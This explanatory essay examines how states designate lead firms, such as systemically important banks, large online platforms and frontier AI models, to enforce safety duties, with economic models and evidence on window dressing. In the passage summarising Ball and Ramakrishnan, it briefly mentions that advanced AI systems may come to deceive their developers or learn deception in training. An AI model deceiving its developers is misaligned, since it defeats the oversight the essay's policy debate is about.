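# State designation of lead firms as a way to enforce safety requirements

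## What it means for a state to designate lead firms

Designation is a formal decision or rule by which a state puts a named firm, or one of its products, services or assets, on a list that carries special consequences. Governments keep lists of banks, water companies, pipelines, social networks and, more recently, AI models. The firms concerned are mostly lead firms, meaning that their size, capability or position makes their conduct matter for a whole sector. If JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lends recklessly and fails, people who never held an account there also suffer losses, whereas the failure of a small savings bank mostly hurts its owners and its deposit insurer. Designation therefore puts heavier duties on the firms that could cause more harm.

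A state can also write one rule for every firm. In 1984, for example, American deposit insurance covered deposits up to $100,000 at insured banks of any size. Or the state can require firms to get a licence before they start operating, as banks must get a charter before they take deposits.

A designated firm is usually already in business. Either it crosses a threshold or an official selects it, and from then on it has duties that its competitors do not. Those competitors can still trade legally, which is the sharpest contrast with licensing, where a firm needs a licence to trade. The perimeter, meaning the line between firms with the special duties and the rest, therefore divides firms within the same market.

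These tools can be combined. JPMorgan holds a charter, follows the rules for all banks and is also on a list of designated firms. But the tools require different work from a regulator. Licensing officers must examine every applicant, including the many who could never do much damage, but they hold a powerful sanction, since a firm without its licence has to close. Officials with a list can spend their time on a few dozen firms, but they know less about everyone else and have to get the list right.

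### Ways of choosing

The simplest way to choose which firms to designate is by formula. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on online platforms, extra duties apply to any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a tenth of its population, whether or not anyone has shown that it has done harm. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that the services with the most users have the most potential for impact. The European Commission keeps the list of designated services up to date, and the duties begin or end four months after it notifies the provider, according to the statutory text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

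A measured value that triggers listing in this way is called a threshold, and legislators can change which firms are covered by changing it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, put stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still choose to apply individual provisions from $100 billion upwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions*, thirteen American bank holding companies were then above the new threshold.

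Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of American regulators that judges case by case which financial firms other than banks to designate. The Council designated three insurers (AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial) and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. By September 2018 three of the four were no longer designated. MetLife had won in court, and the Council had withdrawn its designations of AIG and GE Capital. A firm has more grounds to contest a designation based on judgement than one based on its number of users.

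A state can also choose firms by invitation or open competition. Governments often select companies to support this way. The firm then wants to be on the list, so the state can ask for something in return.

Many schemes mix these methods. The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) for models "with systemic risk". As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

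The debate over whether to designate firms by formula or by judgement is older than the AI Act. In October 2009 three bodies reported to the G20 group of large economies on how to identify systemically important banks: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) advised against fixed cutoffs. An institution that matters little in good times can set off a panic in bad ones, so a fixed cutoff would miss some threats, and firms can game criteria that are too specific.

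Two years later the FSB nevertheless adopted a scoring method for banks and promised to publish it with the data, so that anyone could replicate the result. The same objection still applies to training compute as much as to assets. Hacker and colleagues worry that small models built deep into critical infrastructure will fall below the AI Act's threshold, while heavily trained models that few people rely on will exceed it.

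### What goes on a list, and what comes with it

A state can designate something other than a single firm. Bank lists name whole banking groups. The DSA list names services, so one company can have several entries and also run a smaller service that isn't listed. The AI Act's category applies to models. Dodd-Frank allows the Oversight Council to designate payment, clearing and settlement systems, and in energy or transport the entry may be a single terminal or stretch of pipeline. The choice of unit matters because the duties attach to it. A bank cannot easily lose its status, but a developer can retire a listed model and release another, which somebody must then classify.

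A listing can bring duties, privileges or both. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out the duties for banks: a higher capital buffer, a minimum stock of debt and equity that can absorb losses in a failure, plans for winding the bank up in an orderly way, and closer supervision of how it manages risk. The list includes no privileges, but investors may conclude that the state will rescue a firm it has called too important to fail, and lend to it at lower interest rates. No statute grants this implicit guarantee, and investors may still believe in it even if the government sincerely denies it.

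Four families of lists show how the balance of duties and privileges can vary.

- **Systemically important banks.** The FSB names the global ones, known as G-SIBs, each November and sorts them into five buckets by importance. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports 29 banks on the list of 25 November 2026, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and nobody in the fifth. The fourth bucket means a capital surcharge, extra loss-absorbing capital, of 2.5% of the bank's assets weighted by risk.
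- **Critical infrastructure operators.** These firms run services such as power or water whose failure would harm the public, and the state has identified them as such. British regulations of 2018 on network security automatically cover water companies that supply 200,000 people or more, Thames Water among them.
- **AI developers and models.** The AI Act's general-purpose models with systemic risk are the clearest case. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold.
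- **National champions.** A national champion is a firm that the state selects for support because it is to lead a technology or industry. In 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology gave several companies a field of AI each; Baidu got self-driving cars. This kind of list brings mainly privileges, and safety comes into it only if the state makes it a condition.

### From Continental Illinois to the first list of banks

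Much of the vocabulary comes from the rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the seventh largest in the United States. It had grown fast in the late 1970s on oil and gas loans, many of which it bought from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Illinois law barred it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary depositors and relied on large lenders who could withdraw their money at short notice. Insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. In May 1984 the lenders withdrew their money, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

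On 17 May the regulators announced a $2 billion package. More controversially, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to protect all depositors and general creditors regardless of the $100,000 limit. Later that summer it agreed to take 80 percent of the holding company. Shareholders lost their investment, the top managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC eventually estimated its loss at about $1.1 billion. The regulators feared a chain of failures, because at least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in Continental. It is less clear how likely this was, since researchers who looked for signs of it in other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence.

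In hearings that autumn Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, had just been discussing the eleven largest banks when he admitted to Congress that the government had no way to manage the failure of the very largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered that the country now had "a new kind of bank", one too big to fail. The Wall Street Journal, in a report quoted by the R Street Institute, said that Washington would not at that time let any of the eleven fail. Most banks could still be allowed to fail, and the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* records that many people thought this a serious inequity in deposit insurance.

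No official list existed, yet investors traded as if one did. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) is an event study, which compares share prices around an announcement with the prices one would otherwise expect. Banks that seemed to be covered by the Comptroller's policy gained value, and those left out lost it. Prices followed the newspaper's version of the policy rather than the one the Comptroller had intended. The study captures what investors believed at the time but cannot show whether the favoured banks went on to take more risk. It does suggest that investors' belief in a list can move share prices before an official one exists.

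In 1991 Congress made such rescues harder by requiring the FDIC to get approval from the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary before protecting uninsured creditors on the grounds of financial stability. In 2008 the government supported Bear Stearns and AIG, guaranteed assets at Citigroup and Bank of America, and let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Lehman was not one of the largest firms in absolute terms, yet many analysts blame its failure for the worst of the panic, which is a good reason to look at a firm's connections as well as its size.

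The G20 asked for a common approach in April 2009. The FSB's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, published on 4 November 2011, contained the first official list. It named 29 banks and set surcharges of 1% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, with an empty bucket at 3.5% to discourage banks from growing into it. The FSB objected that governments had too often had no choice but to rescue such firms. Listing was therefore meant to undo the promise of rescue that investors had inferred from the events of 1984, by making the largest banks sturdier and easier to close. The list relied on data from the end of 2009 and included Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that governments had begun to break up the month before.

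### Three meanings of systemic risk

The usual reason for designating a firm is "systemic risk", which means different things in different laws.

In finance, the danger is a breakdown that spreads. The IMF, BIS and FSB paper defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. A fall in house prices that leaves people poorer is therefore not systemic unless it also interrupts some financial service. Each bank manages its own risk and return, and has little reason to allow for the damage its collapse would do to others, which economists call a negative externality. So the IMF, BIS and FSB look at size, interconnectedness and substitutability, meaning whether anyone else could take over the service.

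The EU's Digital Services Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), lists systemic risks without defining the term. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, and minors. A platform can create any of these risks without collapsing. For example, a recommendation system that feeds harmful videos to teenagers does damage while it is working well.

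The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors.

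The criteria differ because each group of lawmakers feared something different. Bank regulators had seen failures spread from firm to firm, so they look at the links between firms. The platform law deals with the effects of services on their users and on public life, so its criterion is the number of users. The AI Act uses training compute as a rough early sign of what the most capable models might make possible. The legal basis explains less of the difference, since both European laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market, but only the AI Act requires an effect on the market. Listed firms' duties differ accordingly. A bank must be able to fail without bringing down others, a platform may have to change its design, and an AI developer must find and reduce the risks of its model.

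Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the properties of single models at the frontier, since research on finance concentrates on how institutions interact. A model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though its dangers and users are the same. Image models that "undress" people in photographs fall outside it because they are not frontier models, however many people they hurt. Hacker and colleagues accept thresholds on practical grounds, because a clear line spares small firms and concentrates enforcement, but they want the law to define systemic risk separately from which models the duties cover. Their reading of the text is fairly secure, because the Commission's AI Office also takes high-impact capabilities to mean those of the most advanced models. Whether that makes the law too narrow is a policy judgement. Similarly, a place on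 any list of designated firms proves that a firm met the criterion, not that it is among the most dangerous.

### What the evidence has to answer

The most obvious test of designation as a way to enforce safety is whether listed firms become safer, which is hard to observe. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, part of an open economics textbook, notes that nobody can directly measure systemic risk, or the extra risk that managers take because they expect a rescue. Researchers instead use stand-ins such as how much a bank borrows relative to its capital. The Congressional Research Service holds that only the failure of a large firm would test whether the too-big-to-fail problem of 2008 still exists.

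Listing may also strengthen the market position of the firms it is meant to restrain, an effect known as entrenchment. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) estimates that buyers in American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004 paid at least $15 billion extra for deals that took them past the sizes commonly thought too big to fail. The status did not yet carry the later surcharges, so the estimate reflects almost only its benefits. If a list imposed heavy duties, firms might pay to stay off it.

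Risk migration is the movement of risky activity from listed firms to unlisted ones, caused by the listing. In banking, the activity could move to smaller banks or non-bank lenders, which CORE Econ gives as a possible side effect of the post-2008 rules. The cause is hard to establish, since an unlisted lender may grow simply because it is cheaper or better run. The same problem arises with AI. If a dangerous capability appears in a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the developer may have stayed below that threshold on purpose, or training methods may have improved so much that the threshold no longer covers the models it was meant to cover.

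## Arguments and economic models for and against concentrating duties

The case for listing a few firms starts from a shortage of inspectors. If an agency with 50 inspectors treats 1,000 firms alike, each inspector has to cover twenty. If it lists ten firms, it can send five inspectors to each, but then nobody watches the other 990. In AI the shortage is acute. Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops that two American research centres held in 2023, gave government agencies' limited expertise as one reason to start with reporting duties and leave heavier ones for later.

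The trade is worthwhile only if the ten firms account for most of the possible harm. Harm often grows with scale, since a flaw in an AI system with a hundred million users can hurt far more people than the same flaw in a system with a thousand. But scale is a poor guide to a danger that needs only one user. A model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is about as dangerous whether its developer has fifty employees or ten thousand.

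Large firms can also afford costs that would put small ones out of business. A $2 million safety audit takes a fifth of the revenue of a firm with sales of $10 million, but 0.02 percent of the revenue of a firm with sales of $10 billion. This is a reason to exempt small firms from the audit, but it does not show that they are safe. American law makes similar allowances in many fields, such as exempting businesses with at most ten employees from keeping certain logs of injuries at work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Governor Gavin Newsom, treats thresholds as the standard way to keep duties in proportion to risk. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment by legal researchers on a draft of that report, agrees that thresholds help to keep rules narrow but warns that fixed numbers go out of date.

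Finally, standards may spread from listed firms to others. A listed firm can write its own duties into contracts with suppliers, and its customers inherit any safety improvements to its product. The spread to customers is easier to see in AI, where many companies build on one developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Safety training by the provider helps all of them, while training by one firm helps only that firm. The provider may still spend too little, because it cannot charge for the full value of the improvement, and a duty on the provider would correct this. The spread to suppliers is less certain, since a supplier can sell a compliant version to listed customers and a cheaper one to everybody else.

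### The argument for regulating AI developers as firms

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for listing AI companies. It argues that characteristics of the developer should trigger the law, rather than those of a model or its use. Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

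One argument for concentrating duties is that the new dangers arise in systems only a few firms build. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with the most capable systems, which may come to deceive their developers, act on their own, or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. These systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and only five to ten firms in the United States build them, so listing the firms is practical.

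They then argue that training compute, the usual trigger, is becoming a worse sign of danger. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 and that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better when it has more computing power to do so. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether developers should count the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. Nor is it clear whether a cheaper model belongs on the list if it uses a more efficient design that a listed model discovered. American states could answer these questions differently.

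According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), compute suited regulators while sheer scale drove progress, because officials could track the chips and energy that large training runs need and roughly predict what a run would produce. Some of these advantages remain, since developers can estimate compute before training starts and data centre operators can check it. The California working group would therefore still allow it as an easy first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a hybrid is worth considering, in which the law covers a firm once it has trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Their objections to compute are therefore reasons not to rely on it alone.

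Triggering duties by testing directly for dangerous abilities is difficult because nobody agrees yet on how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that this approach would discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties, since a developer that found them would become subject to the law.

They reject rules on how models are used because such rules apply too late and cover too much. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users can hardly detect it. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, defined the decisions it covered so broadly that, on their reading, a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an algorithmic impact assessment. But that is one loosely drafted bill, and a narrower one could avoid the problem.

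The main premise is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy may steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee may sabotage the systems that safety depends on. A developer may also own a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug makers. A medicine already on the shelf rarely becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. This reasoning would hold even if there were a perfect test for models.

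The last step is to choose the property of a firm that determines whether the duties apply to it. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, which leaves out start-ups. They argue that spending changes more slowly than technology and that legislators without technical training can understand it.

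The California working group, however, advises against generic thresholds at the level of the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by head count, while a giant from another industry that was only trying out AI could look large. A threshold based on AI spending avoids both mistakes, but it does not deal with the group's other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a small developer can build an influential and possibly risky model. Verification is another weakness, because a trigger based on planned spending invites "null compliance". The group recalls that this was widespread after an earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

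Ball and Ramakrishnan address two further objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay off the list. They reply that bank regulators and bankruptcy courts already see past such arrangements, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the division would be easy to notice. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the leaders. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, and suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think a list would be necessary, because the leading firms would continue to pose risks. How much good the list would do depends largely on how long only the leading firms have a dangerous ability.

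### The boundary problem

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) gives the classic argument against drawing such a line. Regulation that has any effect puts firms inside the line at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves out. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (Brunnermeier, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) explains how this happens. A rule stops banks from doing what they find most profitable, so returns inside the line fall relative to returns outside, and customers and money follow the higher returns. Banks also follow them by opening connected operations outside the line. Before 2007 they did this with separate investment vehicles that they set up but did not run as part of the bank.

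Drawing a line between protected and unprotected firms encourages the unprotected ones to grow in good years. It also encourages runs on them in a crisis, when frightened creditors move their money to the protected firms and the unprotected ones have to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

Brunnermeier and colleagues consider several ways to deal with the boundary between regulated and unregulated finance, and find problems with each. A government could limit its safety net to "narrow" banks that hold only safe assets, but these could not pay competitive interest, and the rest of the system would outgrow them. Once enough voters had money in the rest of the system, politicians would protect it too. A government could forbid banks to lend to unregulated funds, but the funds could set up their own central institution or borrow abroad. Regulating every firm alike, or none, would remove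 the boundary, but they consider both options politically or economically unworkable. They conclude that supervisors will always have a boundary to watch. If no regulated firm is trying to get around a rule, the rule may be having no effect.

Their own proposal is a form of designation. Supervisors would identify the institutions whose failure would seriously disrupt a market, publish the criteria, hear appeals, and remove a firm's designation if it shrank enough. For banks and hedge funds, the proposal therefore intends some risk to move to firms small enough to fail without serious disruption, though many such firms could still fail together if they held the same assets. This works less well in AI, because a dangerous model is no safer when its developer is small.

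Goodhart and Lastra (2010) note in *Border problems* that rules also change at national borders. A designated firm may therefore lose business to a foreign competitor as easily as to a small domestic one.

A firm can avoid designation by staying just below a threshold, even if no business moves to another firm. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people split large payments to stay below that amount. They expect AI developers to become just as creative in accounting for compute. Brunnermeier and colleagues likewise expect firms to cluster below any ceiling on size. A bank that sells assets to stay off a list does reduce the size that worried its supervisor, but a developer that finds a way to report less compute for an equally capable model does not reduce the risk from that model. A scale with several steps, like the buckets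 for global banks, gives firms less reason to stay just below any one threshold.

### Guarantees, capture and rivals' costs

The implicit guarantee works against the duties imposed on listed firms. Lenders who expect a rescue watch the borrower less closely, and cheap credit gives the firm a reason to borrow more. The extra duties must offset these effects before they improve anything. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the list, since investors in 1984 formed their beliefs without an official one. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept the danger and want supervisors to openly regulate the firms they would in practice rescue.

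Another worry is regulatory capture. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries as a rule obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by keeping out new rivals. Designation makes capture easier, because a few firms with a great deal at stake deal with the same officials year after year and know more than those officials. Toner and Fist name capture by powerful incumbents as a risk in AI. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors to Toner and Fist's own workshops, and Toner was on the board of the OpenAI non-profit at the time, which shows how hard capture is to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on large developers for knowledge about AI risks for the foreseeable future.

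Stigler's theory of regulatory capture does not apply directly to designation. Incumbents gain from regulation that burdens newcomers, but designation burdens the incumbents. If they captured the process, they would more probably weaken their own duties than raise barriers to entry.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 theory of raising rivals' costs holds that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more. A uniform rule with a high fixed cost fits this description well, but a duty that applies only to large firms raises their costs and not those of their smaller rivals. Such a duty would raise rivals' costs only if it spread to them, for example if insurers or government buyers began to ask everyone for what the law requires of listed firms, or if legislators extended the law to more firms. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention that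 regulated firms may also gain in a more benign way, because customers may trust them more. Listing therefore seems more likely to entrench firms through cheap borrowing or a good reputation than through the cost of compliance.

### Formal models

Some economists and computer scientists have modeled parts of this dispute mathematically. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a regulator, a generalist firm that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist firm that adapts it to a particular use.

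The game runs in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the generalist.
3. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing.
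5. The product earns rβ₁, so safer products earn more.

The model's main result is that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the product less safe. In the simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the two firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist must make up the difference and still earns 0.0049 by doing so. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in this case, but the specialist now makes all of the investment.

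Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. The effect grows with the generalist's share, and it cannot occur if the required level is at or above what the firms would have reached without the rule.

Regulating both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Both firms would want this outcome even without the law, but the specialist would then cut back once the generalist had paid for its part. Regulation lets them commit to the outcome, which might explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

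The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the improvement (higher powers should give the same result), that revenue rises in proportion to safety, that enforcement is strict, and that there are no competing firms. The result may not hold if buyers cannot see how safe a product is, or do not care. The model also distinguishes firms by their place in the supply chain, while designation usually sorts them by size or capability. It therefore provides an argument against a list that names only the firms that use AI. The argument is weaker against a list that names the developers of general models, because when safety is the only attribute, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever level of safety it receives, so the generalist's improvements carry through to the final product.

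Tsoy's model shows no backfiring. It has several competing downstream firms, bargained fees, and accident costs that fall as firms collect more safety data. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply upstream or downstream, but strict ones cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy covers only lesser errors such as toxic language or bad advice, so the result does not extend to catastrophes. Together, the two models suggest that backfiring is possible but sensitive to modelling assumptions.

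*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to modelling designation, because it puts a stricter safety requirement on an incumbent than on a newcomer. Each company trains a model on data, some of which teaches performance and some safety. The two aims conflict, so the incumbent must give up some performance. A newcomer with limited data can therefore outperform an incumbent with infinite data. With settings based on language models, halving the gap between the two requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by nearly eight or more.

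This is another case of the boundary problem. Stricter duties on the leader make it easier for a less careful company to enter the market and attract customers. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this a race to the bottom for safety. They assume that every user picks the model with the best overall performance and do not consider whether the newcomer survives. They also assume that safety always reduces performance, which is not true of every safety measure.

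Leaving a serious competitor off the list could do even more harm if firms are racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A rule that set one pace for all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the probability only to 53.6 percent.

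These figures describe a scenario, and Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The ranking of the policies matters more than the percentages. Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided the total hazard at a given pace stays the same. Combined with the result of Jagadeesan and colleagues, this is a reason for caution about exemptions, which could bring more laboratories into the race by making entry easier.

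### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how these effects trade off. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose each unit of activity at the listed firms carried a risk of 1 before the listing. Listing cuts this by a share e. A share m of the activity moves to unlisted firms, where each unit is k times as risky as it used to be at the listed firms. Total risk is then (1 − m)(1 − e) + mk. If k is above 1, this is lower than before only if

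m < e / (k − 1 + e).

Suppose listing cuts risk per unit of activity by 40 percent (e = 0.4). If activity that moves to unlisted firms becomes 1.5 times as risky (k = 1.5), total risk is unchanged when 44 percent of activity moves. If it becomes three times as risky (k = 3), that threshold falls to 17 percent. If a quarter of activity moves, total risk falls by 17.5 percent when k = 1.5 but rises by 20 percent when k = 3, even though the listed firms improve by the same amount in both cases.

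If k is 1 or less, total risk falls no matter how much activity moves, which is the hope behind letting banks shrink until they can fail safely. An implicit guarantee lowers e, and standards that spread to unlisted firms lower k. Tougher duties usually raise both e and m, so a regulator cannot judge them by looking only at the listed firms. The formula leaves out activity that is entirely new. It also assumes that risks can be added up, which fails when many small firms get into trouble at the same time.

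Statistical studies of designated banks come closest to measuring e, but they use proxies for risk. Studies of lending by unlisted lenders estimate part of m, usually as the share of loans that moved to them. The quantity k is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing the harm per unit of activity both inside and outside the perimeter. Default rates at unlisted lenders are only partial evidence of this harm, since most bad loans hurt the lender and not the financial system. In AI, tests of models below a threshold provide some evidence about k, but researchers have no agreed unit of risk for e.

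## Statistical studies of designated banks

Banks provide the longest record of how listing affects firms. Regulators have named the global systemically important banks every year since 2011, and they collect detailed data from those banks and from large unlisted ones. Economists have used the data to estimate how much listed banks reduced their risk (e in the break-even formula) and how much of their business went elsewhere (m).

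### How a bank gets its score

The scores come from the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules on bank capital. Under the method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. How likely the bank is to fail plays no part in it. Each year the Committee works through five steps:

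1. It assembles a sample: the 75 banks with the largest total exposures, the banks on the previous year's list, and any others that national supervisors add.
2. Each bank reports 13 figures about its business. They fall into five categories, and each category carries a fifth of the weight.
3. The Committee divides each figure by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000. A bank that handles 3 percent of the sample's payments therefore scores 300 basis points on payments.
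4. It averages the scores within each category, limits the substitutability category to 500, averages the five categories and rounds to a whole number.
5. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. A score of 130 to 229 brings a surcharge of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets. Each further bucket of 100 points adds half a percentage point, up to 2.5 percent, and from 530 points the steps are a full percentage point.

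The table applies this to an invented bank.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Bank's share of sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad | 10% | 2.6% | 260 |
| | Liabilities abroad | 10% | 2.4% | 240 |
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2.1% | 210 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 2.5% | 250 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 2.7% | 270 |
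| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Substitutability | Customers' assets in custody | 6.67% | 1.2% | 120 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 1.8% | 180 |
| | Underwriting of new shares and bonds | 3.33% | 2.1% | 210 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 2.1% | 210 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives | 6.67% | 3.6% | 360 |
| | Assets without an observable market price | 6.67% | 2.7% | 270 |
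| | Securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% | 2.4% | 240 |

The category scores are 250, 210, 240, 170 and 290. Their average is 232, which puts the bank just inside the second bucket, with a surcharge of 1.5 percent. If its risk-weighted assets are €1 trillion, it needs €15 billion of extra common equity, which is money shareholders have invested or profits the bank has kept.

Suppose the bank lets some derivatives contracts expire in December, cutting its derivatives book by just over a tenth and its share from 3.6 to 3.2 percent. Its total score drops to 229.3, which the Committee rounds to 229, and it needs €5 billion less capital. If its share had fallen only to 3.3 percent, it would have scored exactly 230 and its capital requirement would not have changed.

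The surcharge makes a bank safer by adding capital, and being on the list brings closer supervision, but the formula does not reward a bank for lending more carefully or hiring better risk managers. A bank can lower its surcharge only by becoming smaller, simpler or less connected relative to the rest of the sample.

Supervisors can override the formula in exceptional cases. The Committee wants a stronger justification when a bank's home supervisor proposes a lower requirement than when it proposes a higher one.

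### Shrinking for the reporting date

The invented bank's December manoeuvre is called window dressing, which means using short-lived transactions to change the accounts around a reporting date. Until 2021, ten of the score's 12 indicators, with nearly 87 percent of the weight, came from the balance sheet on the last day of the bank's financial year.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, tested whether European banks lowered their systemic importance scores at year-end. They used supervisory data on 166 EU banks to estimate scores for every quarter from the end of 2014 to early 2020. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 basis points across the sample. At designated banks they fell by nearly 20 on average, and at some by more than 70. Without the dip, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements. Three of them would have joined the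 list, and the other ten would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year. Garcia and colleagues estimated that these banks avoided more than €31 billion a year in capital requirements.

Banks may also shrink in December for reasons unrelated to the list. Some taxes and contributions to deposit insurance depend on the year-end balance sheet, and customers may want to wind down their own positions. Two patterns nevertheless suggest that the surcharge plays a role. Listed banks with less room above their capital requirements shrank more. Listed banks that already faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, and so could not have reduced their requirement by lowering their global score, behaved like other large banks that report their figures to the Committee. Garcia and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because banks that also shrink at the end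 of other quarters look steadier in quarterly data than they are.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, also found larger year-end cuts at banks with more to gain from them and at banks whose balance sheets are easier to adjust. Naylor, Corrias and Welz concluded in a working paper for the Basel Committee that banks' attempts to lower their requirements contribute significantly to window dressing, and they warned that it could affect market volatility. Derivatives customers have fewer banks to trade with if several large ones cut back in the same weeks.

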